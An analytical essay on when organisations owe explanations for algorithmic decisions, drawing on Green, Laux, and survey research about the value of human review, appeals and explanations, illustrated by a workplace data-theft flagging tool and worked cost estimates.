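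Scholars whose arguments support a duty to explain don't extend it to every decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites two of them. Binns holds that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. Citron warned in 2008 that people often get no notice of automated decisions and no real chance to challenge them, but would allow decisions that follow fixed rules to be automated. The closest legal requirement is in the EU's Platform Work Directive, which makes platforms give written reasons whenever they restrict a worker's account, though it covers only decisions that hurt the worker.

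*Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) argues that explanations should help people contest a decision, and should therefore also cover why an organisation developed and deployed the system. Peter can tell Ines why he suspended her. But if she objects to the firm treating night work as suspicious at all, she needs an answer from the head of security.

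### Only when a decision hurts someone

Many legislators have chosen a narrower duty. Colorado's law and Article 86 of the EU's AI Act cover decisions that harm the person, who generally has to ask for an explanation. Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms and found twelve laws and bills that let people request human intervention after an automated decision. The case for this approach is that explaining harmless decisions takes time away from helping people in trouble.

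That is a good reason to leave out harmless decisions, but a weaker reason to make people who are harmed ask for an explanation. Green objects that many of them lack the knowledge or means to ask, and that the harm continues while they wait. At Ines's firm, explaining decisions only on request would also save Peter very little time. Even if he upheld all 109 flags in a year, writing a twenty-minute letter for each would take him about 36 hours.

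### Proof from the institution

Green would put the main duty on the organisation. Of the 41 policies, 20 restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that staff can use their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that none of these protects people reliably, because most research finds that people are bad at spotting an algorithm's mistakes. For example, police in London judged a face-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Requiring human oversight can therefore do harm by making a flawed system look safe and shifting blame from the leaders who adopted it to the staff who operate it.

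Under Green's alternative, a government agency would have to justify a system in writing before using it. Some uses would be ruled out however accurate the software was. For the rest, the agency would have to show that the software was reliable and suited the decision. If staff were to oversee the software, the agency would test whether people could do so, usually with laypeople first and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

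Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from similar doubts. Democracies assume that officials may be incompetent or self-interested, and limit the damage with courts, elections and divided powers. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight from this practice. One is that organisations must justify their use of AI and show that their overseers are competent. Others include having groups make some decisions and rotating outside auditors so that the auditors depend less on pleasing one client. Laux would add a third person to the AI Act's double check of face matches if the check is meant to improve competence, because a group of two is usually too small to be more accurate than one person.

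Laux supports Green's call for tests but sees a limit to them. Everyone agrees that deaths and injuries are bad, but people disagree about what makes a decision fair, so a written justification may suggest more certainty than there is.

Wilson and colleagues note that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. This gave companies an incentive to claim human involvement, which is another reason to demand evidence of it.

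A test beforehand would probably have exposed the version of Peter's job in which he only presses "approve". But even after a good result, Ines wouldn't know why she was suspended. If tests showed that reviewers cleared 95% of innocent people, she could still be among the other 5%. The proposal would also have to change for private employers, because they have no voters. Staff representatives could approve the tool instead, but they would need access to the test results and the power to refuse.

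### Software first, people on appeal

If software makes fewer mistakes than people, requiring a human decision means that some innocent people will lose their jobs. Green cites the legal scholar Huq for the view that a general right to a human decision may be unwise. Green would also let software decide mostly or entirely alone if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, because too much human involvement could make the results worse.

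Comparing a courier's selfie with a stored photograph might meet both conditions, if the platform had tested the software on selfies taken in the rain and on couriers of every skin colour. Dismissing Ines would not meet them, because someone has to find out whether she had permission and, if she didn't, whether a warning would be enough.

The proposal also depends on people appealing. A strong appeal process can correct some of an accurate system's mistakes, but it can't make up for a poor system. Suppose Ines's firm let the tool suspend everyone it flagged, 30% of the innocent people appealed, and the appeal panel cleared 90% of those. Of about 100 innocent people, 27 would get their jobs back and 73 would not. If a platform's software were right about 98% of 1,000 blocked drivers, 20 would be innocent, and the same appeal rate and panel would leave about 15 of them blocked.

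The panel also needs people who can still investigate. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns that this skill depends on practice. If Maria saw only a few appeals a year and nobody else at the firm investigated flags, she would have little practice and no experienced colleague to ask.

### Do reasons matter when the decision is right?

Fewer decisions need explaining as a system becomes more accurate, if the only purpose of giving reasons is to help find mistakes. But if people deserve reasons regardless of whether this reveals a mistake, Ines's firm should also explain its decisions to the nine thieves it catches.

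Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested part of this question in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be judged by. The systems varied at random in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and what else they offered.

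| Change to the system | Rise in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides among applicants whom AI has let through, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human re-examines rejections on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
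| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body checks for bias | 6.8 |

People valued an appeal about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants, and the same was true of explanations. They didn't value a human decision-maker more at the higher error rate either. If people wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them. Wang and colleagues think this is consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake, perhaps because it shows respect.

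Another possible explanation, which the researchers point out, is that people doubted an appeal would work in a system with many errors. Respondents may also have chosen quickly. Judging by their pay, they spent about five minutes on average on the whole survey, which is hardly enough to work out how an appeal and an error rate interact. They only slightly preferred a human who saw all the applications to one who saw only those the AI had let through, even though only the first could accept someone the AI would have rejected. This preference didn't grow with the error rate, which suggests that many respondents weren't thinking about how errors get corrected.

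Older research, which Wang and colleagues summarise, makes the respect explanation more plausible. In 1990, Lind and others found that people judged a procedure fairer if they could speak, even when it was too late to change the decision. But in a lending scenario, adding a human supervisor made no difference to how fair people thought the decision was, though they valued explanations and the chance to contest it. The survey may have found a larger effect because the humans in it made the decisions rather than supervising them.

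These studies measure how fair a procedure *seems*. A firm could exploit this by letting Ines talk for an hour and then ignoring her, and she might still feel better treated. A stronger argument for explaining correct decisions is that guilt rarely settles every question. A worker who really did take three files may think dismissal is too harsh, but can't argue this without knowing which files the firm means and which rule it applied. Explanations are therefore useful to people whom the tool flagged correctly, even if they don't care about respect.

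### What can a reviewer add?

The experiments on reviewers support Green's doubts about people who only judge whether a system's output is right. Green calls this harder than making the prediction oneself, because organisations usually adopt software that already predicts better than their staff. But Peter can also ring Ines's manager and learn something that was not in the tool's data. The disagreement about human review is therefore partly about two different jobs, checking an output and investigating a case. A duty to explain adds little if Peter can only put the score into words, but it is much more useful when he has to report what he found by investigating.

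Green also describes a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may never change a sentence. Ines's firm can avoid this problem by using the flag to decide whom Peter investigates, but not as a reason to suspend anyone. The flag would still be useful, because Peter can't investigate 10,000 people.

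### Can security wait for a person?

Some security experts argue that people are now too slow to counter AI-powered attacks. Sinkewicz (2026), in *AI expert warns ‘machine-speed’ cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses*, reports Yagub Rahimov's view that human-led defences may struggle to match coordinated groups of AI agents, though Rahimov sees no need to panic. Nichols (2026), in *AI is Already Powering Cyber-Attacks. Can it Power Cyber Defense?*, argues that defenders can't respond effectively if they depend entirely on "human-scale review cycles". Nichols manages the security business at Elastic, which sells AI-powered defences, but this commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

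*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, and that AI makes attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, replies that attacks have been automated for decades. In 2003, the number of computers infected by a program called SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, so nobody could have approved each response then either. Hutchins recommends preventing attacks rather than reacting faster. He also says that most attackers weren't yet adopting generative AI, but the post appeared on 3 September, before most of the rise that the NCSC describes, so this claim may already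 be out of date.

Fast attacks are a good reason to let software block a login, but not to let it dismiss the login's owner. At Ines's firm, the tool flags about 100 innocent people for every nine thieves. Acting before a review is worthwhile if

9 × *L* > 100 × *C*,

where *L* is the extra loss that acting early prevents per thief, and *C* is what it costs each innocent person. *L* therefore has to be at least about 11 times *C*. If an overnight block costs an innocent worker €20 in lost time, it needs to prevent a loss of about €222 per thief, which it easily could. If a wrongful dismissal costs €30,000, dismissing people before a review would have to prevent about €333,000 per thief *beyond* what the block prevents. A thief who is already locked out can hardly do that much more damage in a day.

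The calculation is different for a platform whose flags are right 98% of the time. If a mistaken block costs a driver €600, blocking at once is worthwhile even if it saves only about €12 per fraudster. But this treats a euro lost by the platform as equal to a euro lost by a driver, who may have rent to pay. The platform should therefore still compensate drivers for mistaken blocks.

More attacks may also make flags on people less reliable. Hutchins describes Emotet, malicious software that sent emails from its victims' accounts, sometimes as replies to real conversations. A tool could easily flag those victims as the culprits. If intruders used 50 more employees' accounts in a year and the tool flagged them all, only nine of the 159 flags at Ines's firm, or about 6%, would point to a thief. The firm should lock those accounts at once, but it would have even more reason to talk to their owners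 before accusing them.

When a measure can't wait, two people can share the duty to explain it. The head of security would explain why the tool is allowed to block an archive at night, and Peter would explain why he kept or lifted the block in the morning.

### What "every" includes

Taken literally, "every decision" includes those about the roughly 9,890 people a year whom the tool doesn't flag. Writing to all of them, at twenty minutes a letter, would take about 3,300 hours, mostly to tell people that nothing had happened.

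One of those people stole data. Peter never saw the case, so he didn't decide to let the thief go, but the head of security chose a threshold that misses one thief in ten. Nobody has to write to the thief to explain the decision, but if customers' data leaks, the head of security should be able to explain the choice of threshold to them. To make that possible, the firm needs a record of the threshold, the software version and the tests behind them.

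A decision to clear someone can be wrong, so Peter should write down why he cleared Ines, in case files from that archive turn up at a competitor a month later. If he questioned her or the tool blocked her access, he should also tell her the result, or she will wonder whether the firm still suspects her. If she noticed nothing, a message would worry her for little benefit, and it would warn a thief whom Peter had cleared by mistake. The firm can publish yearly totals of people it flagged and cleared, and people in the EU can still ask what data it holds about them.

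A decision to clear someone can also hurt another person. If a passenger reports that a driver threatened them and the platform clears the driver, the passenger has a good claim to an explanation, as far as the driver's privacy allows.

| What happened | What the person should get | What the firm should keep |
|---|---|---|
| The tool didn't flag them | Nothing individual | The threshold, software version and test results |
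| Peter cleared them without their noticing | An answer if they ask | A line or two of reasons |
| Peter cleared them after a block or interview | A short note with the result | The decision record |
| Peter suspended or dismissed them | Full reasons, without having to ask | The decision record |
| The firm rejected their complaint about someone else | Reasons, within the limits of privacy | The decision record |

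Explaining these decisions would not take Peter long. If he upheld the flags on nine thieves and ten innocent people, writing the 19 letters would take him a little over six hours a year, and notes on the other 90 people, at two minutes each, would take another three. Investigating all 109 takes about 440 hours. Most of the work that people cite as a reason not to explain decisions is therefore investigation, which the firm owes anyone whose job is at risk.
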